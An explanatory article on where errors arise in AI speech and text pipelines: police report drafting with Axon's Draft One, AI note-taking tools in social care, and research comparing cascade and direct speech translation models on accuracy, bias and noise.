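Six of the county's patrol deputies tried Draft One for 90 days, but not for major incidents or cases that might lead to felony charges. The time savings became less impressive when the setting that plants errors was turned on. Talbot considered the setting essential, and the office decided in November 2025 that the product was not worth public money. In Heber City, one sergeant reported finishing an hour's report in eight minutes, but the setting was off and Sever had not known it existed. The two trials were small and had no common measure of time, but they suggest that part of the advertised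 saving comes from reading the drafts less carefully.

Planted errors could also measure how well officers review, through a method that software testers use to estimate undiscovered bugs. If officers are as likely to find a planted error as a real one, then

real errors in the draft ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose the software plants ten errors, and an officer finds eight of them along with four real ones. The estimated total is 4 × 10/8 = 5 real errors, so one is probably still in the report.

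The method fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, as obvious errors are. Suppose an officer catches all ten planted errors and four real ones. The method then estimates that no errors remain. But if the real errors are plausible enough that the officer notices only half of them, four are still in the report. A useful test would plant errors like those the software makes, such as a dropped "not" or a statement assigned to the wrong person. This would be riskier, because any planted errors the officer missed would have to be removed automatically before the report reached a court.

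Draft One's logs do not seem to support such a measurement. The logs that EFF describes record whether an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not which errors the officer found.

Sever expects later readers to catch what an officer misses, since a supervisor and then the records department check each report. But neither was at the scene, so they are more likely to notice an absurd error like the frog than a false but ordinary detail. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, expects some officers to cut their review to 30 seconds. He also warns that reading the draft could change an officer's memory of the event. This would weaken the review, because officers check the draft mainly against their memory unless someone replays the recording. An officer might also repeat the software's version in court, believing it to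 be true.

### Why investigators cannot trace an error

To find out which stage caused a mistake, an investigator needs what each stage produced.

| Records that survive | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Final report only | Whether the report contradicts itself or other evidence |
| Final report and recording | Whether the report differs from what people said |
| The same, plus the AI's draft | Whether the software or the officer introduced the difference |
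| The same, plus the transcript | Whether the recogniser or the language model introduced it |

Officers using Axon's Draft One copy the finished text into their department's records system, and the draft disappears when they close the window. An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that the company does not store the original draft, "and that's by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

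The recording usually remains, but running the software on it again may not reproduce the lost draft, because language models can give different answers to the same input and the company may have changed the model since. If a report contains a false confession, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check whether the software wrote it. EFF worries that officers who lie could use this excuse.

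Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* prints Axon's reply that Draft One mirrors how police have long written reports, with departments keeping only the final version. An Axon colleague of the product manager compared it to an officer revising a report in a word processor. EFF answers that a word processor holds one person's successive thoughts, whereas a Draft One report combines text from two sources. EFF's distinction is more useful for tracing errors, because the AI's draft comes from a separate stage with its own kinds of mistakes, while an officer's discarded sentences come from the same person who signs the final report.

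Some police departments cannot tell which reports began as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. Palm Beach County could list them only because it requires a disclosure in every report, which staff can search for. When Frederick's police had trouble finding their own AI-assisted reports, Axon exported a list from its internal records.

This also makes it hard for outsiders to test whether the software treats people differently. Axon says its studies found no statistically significant difference between races in how complete, consistent or severely worded the drafts were. In April 2024 it promised a more detailed report, which the Park Record could not find. A researcher repeating the test on real cases would need the drafts, since officers' edits could hide a difference or create one.

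A California bill, SB 524, required police to disclose their use of AI and keep the first draft for as long as the final report. EFF pointed out in July 2025 that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance.

### Errors in social care records

Social workers use similar tools to write up visits and meetings. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, published "Scribe and prejudice?", a study of these tools. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers but also with managers and outside experts. Parker (2026), an associate director of the Institute, reports in the article *Scribe and prejudice?* that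 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025.

In the most serious error, the AI's notes said a client had shown signs of suicidal thinking, although the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker who found the error feared consequences "further on down the road" if the statement had gone into the case notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. An entry there could have affected later decisions about the client's care, and another agency might have repeated it as established fact.

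The social worker caught the error by comparing the notes with their own memory of the conversation. Nobody has reported which stage produced it. The recogniser might have mistranscribed a phrase or added one that nobody said, as Whisper did in about 1.4% of segments in the 2023 audit. The language model might instead have inferred suicidal thoughts from a remark about low mood. These errors need different fixes, but the finished notes alone don't show which one occurred.

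Other errors are easier to trace to one stage. One social worker had seen a child's file that contained wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat. The recogniser probably transcribed the remarks about the cat correctly, and the summariser failed to leave them out. Poor selection can also make a record miss what matters, even if every sentence in it is true. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, gave a more worrying example in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by a Scottish centre for children's care. A document might mention the weather or a pet when it should have focused on the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child.

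The tools also changed the tone of the records. Several social workers found it too formal and academic, and one called the way the tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting the text. The tone matters because people who grew up in care may later ask to read their files.

#### How carefully social workers check

Some interviewees checked each document line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others said they spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that advises people on their rights to social care, notes that the check took some staff an hour and others only minutes.

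Bruff said that no interviewee admitted to leaving AI errors in their own records, because they were all confident that they caught them. But several had seen what they thought were AI errors in colleagues' work. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but some were probably missing errors too. People cannot report mistakes they don't notice, so interviews are a poor way to learn how many errors get through, though they are useful for learning what kinds occur.

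The councils' own evaluations did little to fill this gap, since most focused on time saved. One manager wanted to know whether the tool would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If managers fill the saved time with extra visits, staff will have less time for checking. Parker argues that councils should protect time for review and include it when they calculate costs and benefits.

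Social workers who used the tools reported benefits. One said the tool had halved their workload, and another had stopped working at weekends and late at night. Several felt more present with families because they no longer had to take notes. Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours of administration a week on average. The council trained 1,100 people but let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly.

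These benefits also affect accuracy. Overworked staff who write their notes days later omit or misremember details, and some social workers said the AI recorded details they would have forgotten. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might produce records as good as or better than an overworked social worker's own. A count of AI errors alone can't settle whether a council should use the tools. To compare the two kinds of record, researchers would have to check both against recordings of the same meetings and count the errors in each.

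Managers at Morgan's council also review the records, partly to make sure that they are personal and don't look as if AI wrote them. This may improve the style, but it could also remove a warning sign for later readers. The Institute instead wants AI-generated records clearly marked so that a judge or another social worker knows to treat them with care. Like a police supervisor, a manager who was not at the meeting can judge the wording more easily than the facts.

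Councils disagree about where the tools are safe to use. Some ban them from assessments required by law, while others allow them if the social worker reviews the result and the person consents. Some police forces doubt the accuracy of AI transcription and prohibit it in meetings they attend with social workers and children. In many places, individual social workers decide. They "assume full responsibility" for the tools even though they cannot inspect the models behind them, according to the Institute's report, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

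### A bias that no single summary reveals

Careful review may not catch an error that appears only when someone compares many summaries. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (LSE, 2025) describes how Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether language models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. Rickman took real case notes about 617 adults who received social care, swapped the person's gender in a copy of each, and had language models summarise both versions. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person.

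Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. When the notes described the same needs in a woman, it was more likely to omit them or describe them in milder terms. Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, showed no such difference, so the bias is avoidable.

The error arose entirely in the text stage, since no speech recognition was involved. In a full chain, a perfect transcript would lead to the same biased summary, and tests that compare transcripts with recordings would not detect the bias.

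A social worker who checked one of Gemma's summaries might find nothing wrong either. If the notes say that a woman is unable to wash without help and the summary says that she has some difficulty with washing, that looks like reasonable shortening. The social worker would see the problem only by comparing the summary with one for an otherwise identical man. Parker similarly says that social workers may find low-level gender bias harder to spot than invented content. A council could instead run Rickman's swap test on a tool before buying it and again after each update.

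Councils decide how much care to provide based on perceived need, so a small, consistent difference in wording could affect many decisions, even if it was too small to see in any one of them. The experiment does not show that any woman received less care. Rickman could not establish which models councils use, and a social worker who knows the client may not be swayed by a mildly worded summary.

### What a reviewer can catch

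The same limits apply to the doctors who sign AI-written notes. Anderson and colleagues tested five products on simulated visits and found that about three quarters of the errors in key facts were omissions. A doctor can check a false statement against their memory of the visit, but has to recall an omitted fact without a prompt.

Suppose a draft contains one false statement and three omissions, and that doctors notice 90% of false statements but only 30% of omissions. The signed note will still have an average of 2.2 errors, 2.1 of them omissions, so review will have removed less than half of the errors. A hospital that measured only false statements would conclude that its doctors were catching 90% of errors.

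The real catch rates are harder to establish. Anderson and colleagues graded the notes the software produced from recordings, and Rabotin and colleagues did much the same with scripted interpreting mistakes. Neither experiment measured what a doctor would have corrected after seeing a real patient. Guo and colleagues interviewed clinicians, who could describe the errors they had edited but not the ones they had overlooked. A direct measurement would compare the recording, transcript, draft and signed note from the same visit, and all four would have to be kept long enough for someone to check them.

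Patients who read the note soon after a visit might catch some errors that the doctor missed, such as an omitted symptom. Speech recognisers often do worse on people with little English or a speech impairment, and these patients may also find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Lucas Seuren, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, says that little thought has gone into patients' experience of AI scribes and that their stories may be lost. Seuren expects this to most affect people whom health and care services already serve badly.

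People care a great deal about whether someone reviews AI-written notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) examines public attitudes to these tools in social care. At the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers described an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned English carers to read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third did not mention a check.

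Participants gave lower ratings on nearly every question when the check was left out, including whether the process was fair and open. When the check was included, they rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The scenario did not specify how thorough the check was, so participants who approved of it could have pictured anything from a two-minute skim to an hour of line-by-line reading.

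## Speech translation: pipelines against direct models

Incident reports rarely show which stage of a cascade caused an error. A better test of the design is to run the same recordings through a cascade and a direct model, which uses no intermediate transcript, and compare the results. Speech translation researchers have done this for years.

Researchers introduced direct speech translation models in 2016 and 2017, partly to avoid error propagation. A model that never produces a transcript can't carry a transcription error into its translation. But Sperber and colleagues (2019) found in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* that direct models need more data than cascades.

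By 2021 the difference in quality between strong pipelines and strong direct models had become small, as Bentivogli and colleagues (2021) found in *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*. They also examined the systems' errors by hand and found that the direct models more often undertranslated, conveying only part of the meaning.

Large language models then put cascades ahead again. IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken language translation, runs campaigns in which research teams submit systems for comparison. According to Papi and colleagues, cascades outperformed direct models across several language pairs in both the 2024 and 2025 campaigns, especially cascades that combined a strong recogniser with a capable language model. A cascade can adopt a better translator by replacing one component, while a direct model must be retrained.

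### Speech LLMs in a broad comparison

Speech LLMs could change the result again because they combine direct access to the audio with a large language model's command of text. Papi and colleagues compared six of them with four older direct models (Whisper, Seamless, Canary and OWSM) and 12 cascades. Each cascade used one of those four models as the recogniser and paired it with one of three language models (Aya, Gemma 3 and Tower+). The comparison covered 16 datasets, 13 language pairs that all included English, and nine conditions such as noise, accents and long recordings.

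Most of the datasets had no human translations to compare with, so the main score came from xCOMET, a model that rates a translation out of 100. A translation into the wrong language got the lowest possible score. When two systems differ by two points on this scale, people agree about which is better roughly 90% of the time.

| System | Design | Read sentences, from English | Read sentences, into English | Parliamentary speeches, from English | YouTube clips, from English |
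|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Direct | 88.6 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 26.6 |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Voxtral | Speech LLM | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech LLM | 82.2 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 38.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Speech LLM | 71.0 | 88.1 | 68.3 | 39.8 |

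Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades were the most reliable systems overall. On sentences read aloud in English and translated into other languages, all 12 cascades scored between 91.7 and 93.6, while the speech LLMs ranged from 71.0 to 94.7. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3-Omni, from China's Alibaba, matched or beat the best cascades in several tests, but the other four speech LLMs were well behind.

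A cascade still depends heavily on its recogniser when the audio is difficult. On the YouTube clips, which have background noise, Aya scored about 66 with transcripts from Whisper or Canary, 53.7 with OWSM and 36.6 with Seamless. The translator was always the same, so the differences came from the transcripts. Seamless may have done worst because it mainly handles single sentences, while the clips last 30 to 50 seconds. On English sentences read aloud, Aya scored 93.2 with either Whisper or Seamless, so a test on clean speech alone would not have revealed this weakness.

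Papi and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on some of the same tests, and it scored about as well as the best open models. Neither this comparison nor the later one of spoken output, described below, includes the live-translation model Google announced in June 2026.

#### The same language model in both designs

A speech LLM may beat a cascade simply because it contains a better language model. In a matched comparison, both systems use the same language model, so they differ mainly in how they handle audio. Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni, which is built on the text model Qwen3, with four cascades that also used Qwen3.

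Qwen3-Omni beat the cascade of Whisper and Qwen3 in all seven general tests, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. When compared with the best of the four cascades in each test, it won five of the seven, by at most 1.4 points. This second comparison favours the cascades, because a developer normally has to choose a recogniser before seeing the results. However, Alibaba trained Qwen3-Omni further, partly on the outputs of larger Qwen models, and this could explain part of its lead. Direct access to audio therefore seems to help a little on ordinary recordings, if the model has had enough speech training.

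### Noise, stammering, names and long talks

When Papi and colleagues added background speech to the recordings, every system's score fell by at least 38%. Five of the six speech LLMs handled the noise at least as well as the cascades and older direct models.

Papi and colleagues then read some of the output. Recognisers often invented text when the audio was noisy. The language models in the cascades had no access to the audio, so they passed the invented text on or amplified it. Critics of cascades had predicted this amplification. The researchers give no count of such cases, so it is unclear how much of the cascades' loss these errors caused.

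For stammered speech, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of design. The test recordings were audiobooks into which software had inserted repeated sounds, repeated words, interjections and drawn-out syllables. The scores of Seamless, OWSM and Phi-4-Multimodal fell by 43% to 75%, while Voxtral, DeSTA2 (a speech LLM) and the cascades with Whisper were the most robust. Voxtral, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio all use an encoder from Whisper, yet Qwen2-Audio's score fell about five times as much as Voxtral's and twice as much as DeSTA2's. How a developer connects the encoder to the language model evidently matters too. Real stammered speech may differ considerably from these edited recordings.

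Dialects produced one of the clearest differences between cascades and speech LLMs. In recordings of 36 speakers from China, the cascades scored 32% to 49% lower on regional dialects than on standard Mandarin, while the five speech LLMs that could be tested scored 14% to 28% lower. OWSM scored only 1.8% lower when it translated directly, but it was one of the weakest translators in the comparison, so the small drop may only mean that it translated both Mandarin and the dialects badly.

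Names were a problem for every design. In parliamentary speeches, the cascade of Whisper and Aya reproduced 65.1% of names and 79.2% of technical terms exactly, compared with 65.8% and 81.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some misses are harmless, because a match requires the same spelling and capitalization as the reference. Papi and colleagues report that cascades with Tower+ did best on names, followed by Qwen3-Omni, but their comparison with Gemini lists 74.5% for Qwen3-Omni, which is hard to reconcile with that order. The cascades with the best overall scores on these speeches used Canary and were not the most accurate on names, so a buyer who compared only overall scores could choose a system that gets more names wrong.

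Long recordings caused the most extreme failures. DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio lost 91% to 94% of their scores when translating an entire conference talk instead of single sentences. Cascades with Canary or OWSM lost almost nothing. Canary's software cuts a recording into overlapping pieces of 30 to 40 seconds, transcribes them and merges the text, so the language model only has to handle a long document, which language models do well. Voxtral, the strongest speech LLM on long talks, also processes audio in 30-second pieces, but it joins their numerical representations before they reach the language model.

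### Errors marked by hand

Automatic scores don't show what kind of mistake a system made. Papi and colleagues therefore asked native speakers to mark the errors that one system of each design made in translating 60 items in each of eight language pairs. The cascade of Canary and Aya averaged 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and Seamless 78.3.

The ranking of the three systems varied by language pair, so an average over eight pairs is a poor guide to any one of them. Seamless scored highest from English into Spanish, with 89.6 against 80.3 for the cascade, but from English into Chinese it scored 54.9 against the cascade's 76.0.

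| Type of error | Canary + Aya (cascade) | Voxtral (speech LLM) | Seamless (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 71 | 64 | 77 |
| Wrong term | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Overtranslation (more meaning than the original) | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Omission | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Undertranslation | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| All errors, including other types | 157 | 155 | 167 |

The three designs made similar numbers of errors, mostly of the same types. Voxtral had 19 omissions and undertranslations, compared with 10 for the cascade. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it agrees with what Bentivogli and colleagues found for older direct models. If the difference is real, it matters more than its size suggests, because omissions are hard to notice.

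Overtranslation, or adding meaning that the speaker never expressed, was about twice as common in the two systems that contain a large language model as in Seamless, which doesn't. A speech LLM also overtranslates, so the fault is not specific to cascades.

### Gender errors that begin in the text stage

English job titles seldom show whether a person is a man or a woman, but many other languages require the translator to choose. In the sentence "The mechanic phoned the client because she had found the fault", "she" refers to the mechanic, so a Spanish translation should use "la mecánica" rather than the masculine "el mecánico".

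Papi and colleagues tested this with WinoST, a set of spoken English sentences in which the wording reveals the person's gender. They calculated how well each system handled men and women, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the score for men:

gender gap = 100 × (score for men − score for women) / score for men

A gap of zero means equal treatment, and a negative figure means the system did slightly better on women. The test included every combination of four recognisers and three language models, so it shows which stage the gap comes from.

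| Recogniser | With Tower+ | With Aya | With Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | −3.9 | 17.8 | 26.1 |
| Seamless | −3.1 | 19.0 | 26.5 |
| Canary | −4.0 | 17.7 | 25.7 |
| OWSM | −4.2 | 18.9 | 25.2 |

Changing the recogniser moves the gap by at most 1.3 points, while changing the language model from Gemma 3 to Tower+ moves it by about 30. The error therefore comes from the text stage, and a better recogniser would not fix it. The sentence contains the word "she", but the translator relies on what it learned about mechanics. Most systems also did worse when the person's job went against the stereotype for their gender, which fits this explanation.

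Models that translate speech without a transcript still show the bias. Voxtral had a gap of 8.6 and Qwen3-Omni had a gap of 12.2, both smaller than the gaps for cascades with Aya or Gemma 3 but larger than those for cascades with Tower+. The gap was 48.1 for Qwen2-Audio, 65.8 for Phi-4-Multimodal, and 30.9 for Seamless, an older direct model.

WinoST leaves out sentences where the voice is the only clue to the speaker's gender, such as "I'm tired", which an Italian woman and an Italian man would say differently. A transcript of such a sentence loses that clue. But a direct model that used it would be guessing a person's gender from the sound of their voice, and would get some people wrong.

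### When the translation is spoken

Spoken translation adds a synthetic voice, which can spoil a correct translation or carry over something that the words leave out. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) present COMPASS, a set of 46 automatic measures of translation quality, naturalness, timing, similarity to the original speaker's voice and other properties. They applied it to 1,248 combinations of system and language, then looked closely at four systems.

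Seamless and Qwen3-Omni produce translated speech end to end. The three-stage cascade uses Whisper to transcribe, Gemma 3 to translate and CosyVoice3 to speak. The two-stage system combines both designs. Voxtral translates the audio directly into text and Chatterbox reads the text aloud, so the system has no transcript in the original language.

The table gives averages over ten languages. Koudounas and colleagues scored the spoken translations by transcribing the synthetic speech with Whisper and rating the transcripts.

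| System | Written translation, into English | Translation as heard, into English | Translation as heard, from English | Similarity to speaker's voice, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (Voxtral, Chatterbox) | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.915 |
| Three-stage (Whisper, Gemma 3, CosyVoice3) | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.716 | 0.805 |
| Seamless | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.777 | 0.606 |

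Which system does best depends on whether testers score the text or the speech. For translation into English, Qwen3-Omni had the best written translations, but the two-stage system came first when the same measure was applied to the speech. For translation from English, the three-stage cascade's text overlapped most with human translations, scoring 57.3 against 54.1 for the next system, but the cascade came last when Koudounas and colleagues scored the speech.

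Part of that fall comes from switching to a different measure. The synthetic voice probably also contributed, because Whisper recognised only 65% of the words in the cascade's speech, compared with 75% to 78% for the other systems. The cascade did especially badly when translating into Hindi and Korean, for which voice developers have less training data. A poor voice can spoil the output even when the recogniser and the translator work correctly.

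When translating a set of short recordings into English, the three-stage cascade also repeated phrases over and over for several Romance languages. Its written translations scored 0.394 for Spanish, compared with 0.813 for German. The speech synthesis stage read the repetitions aloud very clearly, and the cascade had the highest word accuracy of the four systems on the set, even though its translations were the worst.

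Koudounas and colleagues take the loops as a sign that cascades are vulnerable to error propagation. But they attribute the loops to text generation and don't show that a wrong transcript caused them. If Gemma 3 would also have looped on a perfect transcript, the later stages merely failed to stop the error. An oracle condition, in which Gemma 3 receives correct transcripts, would settle this.

#### Which system people preferred

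Koudounas and colleagues also had native speakers of the languages involved compare the four systems on three kinds of material. Three people judged each clip. The medical material was 40 clips of doctors or patients speaking, each 8 to 14 seconds long, translated between English and Chinese.

| System | First choice, into English | First choice, into Chinese | Overall quality out of 5, both directions |
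|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage cascade | 60% | 80% | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 20% | 13% | 3.64 |
| Two-stage system | 20% | 7% | 3.31 |
| Seamless | 0% | 0% | 1.92 |

The cascade was thus the first choice 70% of the time on average. Koudounas and colleagues conclude that a separate translation component was more valuable here than an end-to-end design. The evidence is thin, because the systems also differ in their language models and voices. Gemma 3 may handle Chinese medical vocabulary better than Voxtral. A matched comparison with the same voice would test the design more fairly.

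A preference also doesn't show that a system is safe. The best of four clips can still contain the wrong dose, and will if all four do. The evaluators also rated whether medical terms were correct and whether they would trust the service as a patient, but no automatic measure reliably predicted those ratings.

Preferences differed for other material. For European Parliament podcasts, the two-stage system tied with the human version for first place when translating into English, but people chose the human version 89% of the time when the translation was from English. For emotional dialogue in Japanese and English, people preferred the official dubbing for every clip. Results from medical conversations don't carry over to entertainment, or vice versa.

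#### Keeping the speaker's voice

The two-stage system preserved the speaker's voice better than Qwen3-Omni, even though direct models never reduce the voice to text. It scored 0.915 for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 0.606 for Qwen3-Omni. The text-to-speech programs in the cascades can copy a person's voice from a recording, while end-to-end systems generally have a limited set of voices.

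If the last stage of a pipeline receives the original audio as well as the translated text, it can restore some of what the text lost, such as the speaker's voice. It can't correct the translation, though, and a familiar voice may make a wrong sentence more convincing.

### Softening the hand-over

Engineers have tried to keep the advantages of a cascade while giving the translator more than a single fixed transcript. Min and colleagues gave the translator several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts, along with features taken from the audio. The translator can't pick a word missing from every candidate, which is one reason to include the audio features.

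Another approach is to train the recogniser and translator together, so that the recogniser learns to avoid the mistakes that damage translations most. Tran and colleagues reviewed such work in 2022 and tested a version that takes several possible transcripts into account. They found that the gains could disappear when they compared it with a strong ordinary cascade. Some of the reported benefit of joint training may therefore have come from comparing it with weak cascades.

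DeSTA2, one of the speech LLMs that Papi and colleagues tested, gives its language model both a transcript and a representation of the audio. This makes it a kind of triangle model, which in theory should never do worse than the cascade it extends. But DeSTA2 scored about 78 on read sentences, while every cascade scored at least 88. It held up well on stammered speech but failed almost completely on long talks.

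However, DeSTA2 is a poor test of the idea because it uses a small version of Whisper and an older language model, and its developers trained the connection between them on only 155 hours of recordings. The result shows that access to both the audio and the transcript isn't enough. The model also needs enough training data to learn when to rely on each.

A speech LLM can also write a transcript and then a translation in a single output. The translation can draw on both the transcript and the audio, and investigators get a record of the words the model recognized. But a wrong word in the transcript may still affect the translation, much as it would in a cascade.

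### Rare harm and average scores

Neither large comparison measured how often a system reverses a negation or invents an insult. Papi and colleagues left out toxicity and safety because they knew of no public dataset for testing either in speech translation.

Average quality scores do not measure rare harm. Suppose one system scores 90 on each of 1,000 sentences. Another scores 90.5 on 995 of them but only 40 on the other five, because it reverses the meaning of instructions such as "do not take this with alcohol". Its average is 90.25, so it ranks higher. If each reversal lowers a sentence's score by 50 points, reversing 40 sentences in 1,000 would lower the average by only two points. These figures assume that the scoring model detects every reversal, which it may not.

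The gender results show the same weakness with real figures. On read sentences from English, Whisper with Gemma 3 scored 92.9 and Whisper with Tower+ scored 93.2, a difference few people would notice. But their gender gaps were 26.1 and −3.9, which only a test designed to look for gender errors revealed.

Lost tone is even harder to detect from these scores. In the comparison by Papi and colleagues, cascades handled emotional speech better than every speech LLM except Qwen3-Omni, even though a cascade's language model never receives the speaker's tone. An earlier study found that direct models used intonation better. The two results may not conflict, because xCOMET rates written text. A translation that turns a sarcastic "that's just great" into sincere praise can be accurate word for word and get a high score.

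Translated speech can sound pleasant even when it loses the original emotion. For the emotional dialogue clips, Koudounas and colleagues found that systems with higher automatic ratings for clean, natural speech tended to get lower human ratings for matching the original emotion. This pattern is tentative because they compared only five versions, including the official dubbing. They suspect that very clean synthesis removes some of the expression.

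Earlier cases suggest that harmful translations can start in either transcription or translation. If Louise Littlejohn's phone had translated the garage's voicemail as well as transcribing it, the translation stage would have received an insult, and an accurate translation would have kept it. A direct model might have processed the caller's speech more accurately, or it might have got the same words wrong. In the NHK subtitles, by contrast, the disputed island name probably came from the translation stage.

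Researchers would need to check far more sentences than they have so far to find out which design causes less of this harm. The hand-marked comparison covered 480 items per system. Even if none of those translations had reversed the speaker's meaning, the true rate could still be about six in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that a system reverses meaning less than once in 1,000 sentences, testers would need about 3,000 representative sentences with no reversals.

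## Speech language models against pipelines in other tasks

Most of the translation comparisons scored systems on average quality, and two systems with the same average can fail on different sentences. To find out whether direct models fail differently from cascades, researchers have to compare the two systems' outputs item by item. This is easier for questions, commands and classification, where an answer is either right or wrong.

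### The cascade equivalence hypothesis

Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis predicts that a speech LLM and a cascade with the same language model will make the same errors when the transcript contains all the information the task needs, as it does for identifying the topic of a news story. The prediction assumes that both systems recover the same words from the audio.

Billa tested the prediction by comparing three open speech LLMs (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal) with matched cascades, each pairing Whisper with the speech LLM's own language model. A fourth speech LLM, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no matched cascade because its language model is not public.

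One measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that coincide by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. The other measure was how often two systems chose the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong. Each news story in this test had four possible topics, three of them wrong, so two systems that picked wrong topics at random would choose the same one a third of the time.

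| Task | Kappa, Ultravox and its matched cascade | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 96% | 33% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.78 | 85% | 25% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.75 | only one wrong answer possible | – |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 68% | 17% |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 0.55 | only one wrong answer possible | – |

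Ultravox behaved much like its cascade on the three tasks that depend on words, and less so on emotion and sarcasm. When both systems misclassified a news topic, the transcript was correct 81% of the time. For example, both classified a story about Cisco and Microsoft becoming software partners as business instead of technology. A better recogniser or direct access to the audio would not fix this error, because the fault lies in the language model. On sentiment, by contrast, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

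On commonsense questions, Ultravox agreed more with a cascade that used its own language model (kappa 0.78) than with one that used a different model (0.65). Without matching the models, researchers would have attributed disagreements caused by different language models to the handling of audio.

Qwen2-Audio diverged from its matched cascade, with a kappa of only 0.54 on sentiment, but this did not make it better. On sarcasm, its kappa was 0.05, almost no agreement beyond chance, and its accuracy was 52.8% on a binary question. The hypothesis therefore describes some speech LLMs well and others poorly.

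Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) found a related pattern in newer models. In *Beyond the Transcript*, they tested 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 36 tasks that depend mainly on words. They replaced each recording with synthetic readings of its transcript, and separately added the recording to the written transcript. The original recording added almost nothing to the words, changing average accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.2 percentage points. These averages don't show whether the models made the same errors with and without the original recording.

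### Looking for a transcript inside the model

If a speech LLM works like a cascade, something like a transcript should form inside it. Billa looked for one with the logit lens, which uses a language model's own output step to convert the numbers partway through its processing into words.

In Ultravox, recognisable words emerged in the later layers. At the last layer, 34% of the decoded pieces of text appeared in the correct transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the decoded text included "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio reached at most 23%, and its decoded text consisted of fragments that mixed several languages.

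Billa then gave Ultravox's decoded text to a separate copy of its language model. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94), because a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic. On sentiment, the kappa was only 0.14, so the decoded text is too rough to account for everything Ultravox does with a recording. An investigator could not rely on it for details such as dates or the word "not".

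In a further experiment, Billa removed the word-predicting patterns from the models' internal states, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing the same number of random patterns lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that both models depend on an internal text representation.

That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it less strongly than it first appears to. Accuracy on sentiment also fell to zero, although guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers. The erasure was active both while they processed the audio and while they wrote their answers, which are also text. The collapse could therefore reflect damage to the models' ability to write anything, and not just the loss of a hidden transcript.

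### The conflict over noise

The two designs should differ more on noisy audio, where a recogniser loses words that a direct model might still recover. The evidence conflicts on which design performs better in noise.

Billa found that with several people talking in the background at an SNR of 0 dB, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on the word-based tasks, while the speech LLMs lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade in clean audio but 5.6 points behind it in noise.

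Jung and Choi found the opposite in the Korean question-answering experiment. The speech LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni, outscored its nearly matched cascade by 0.037 F1 in clean audio, 0.053 at 0 dB and 0.112 at −10 dB.

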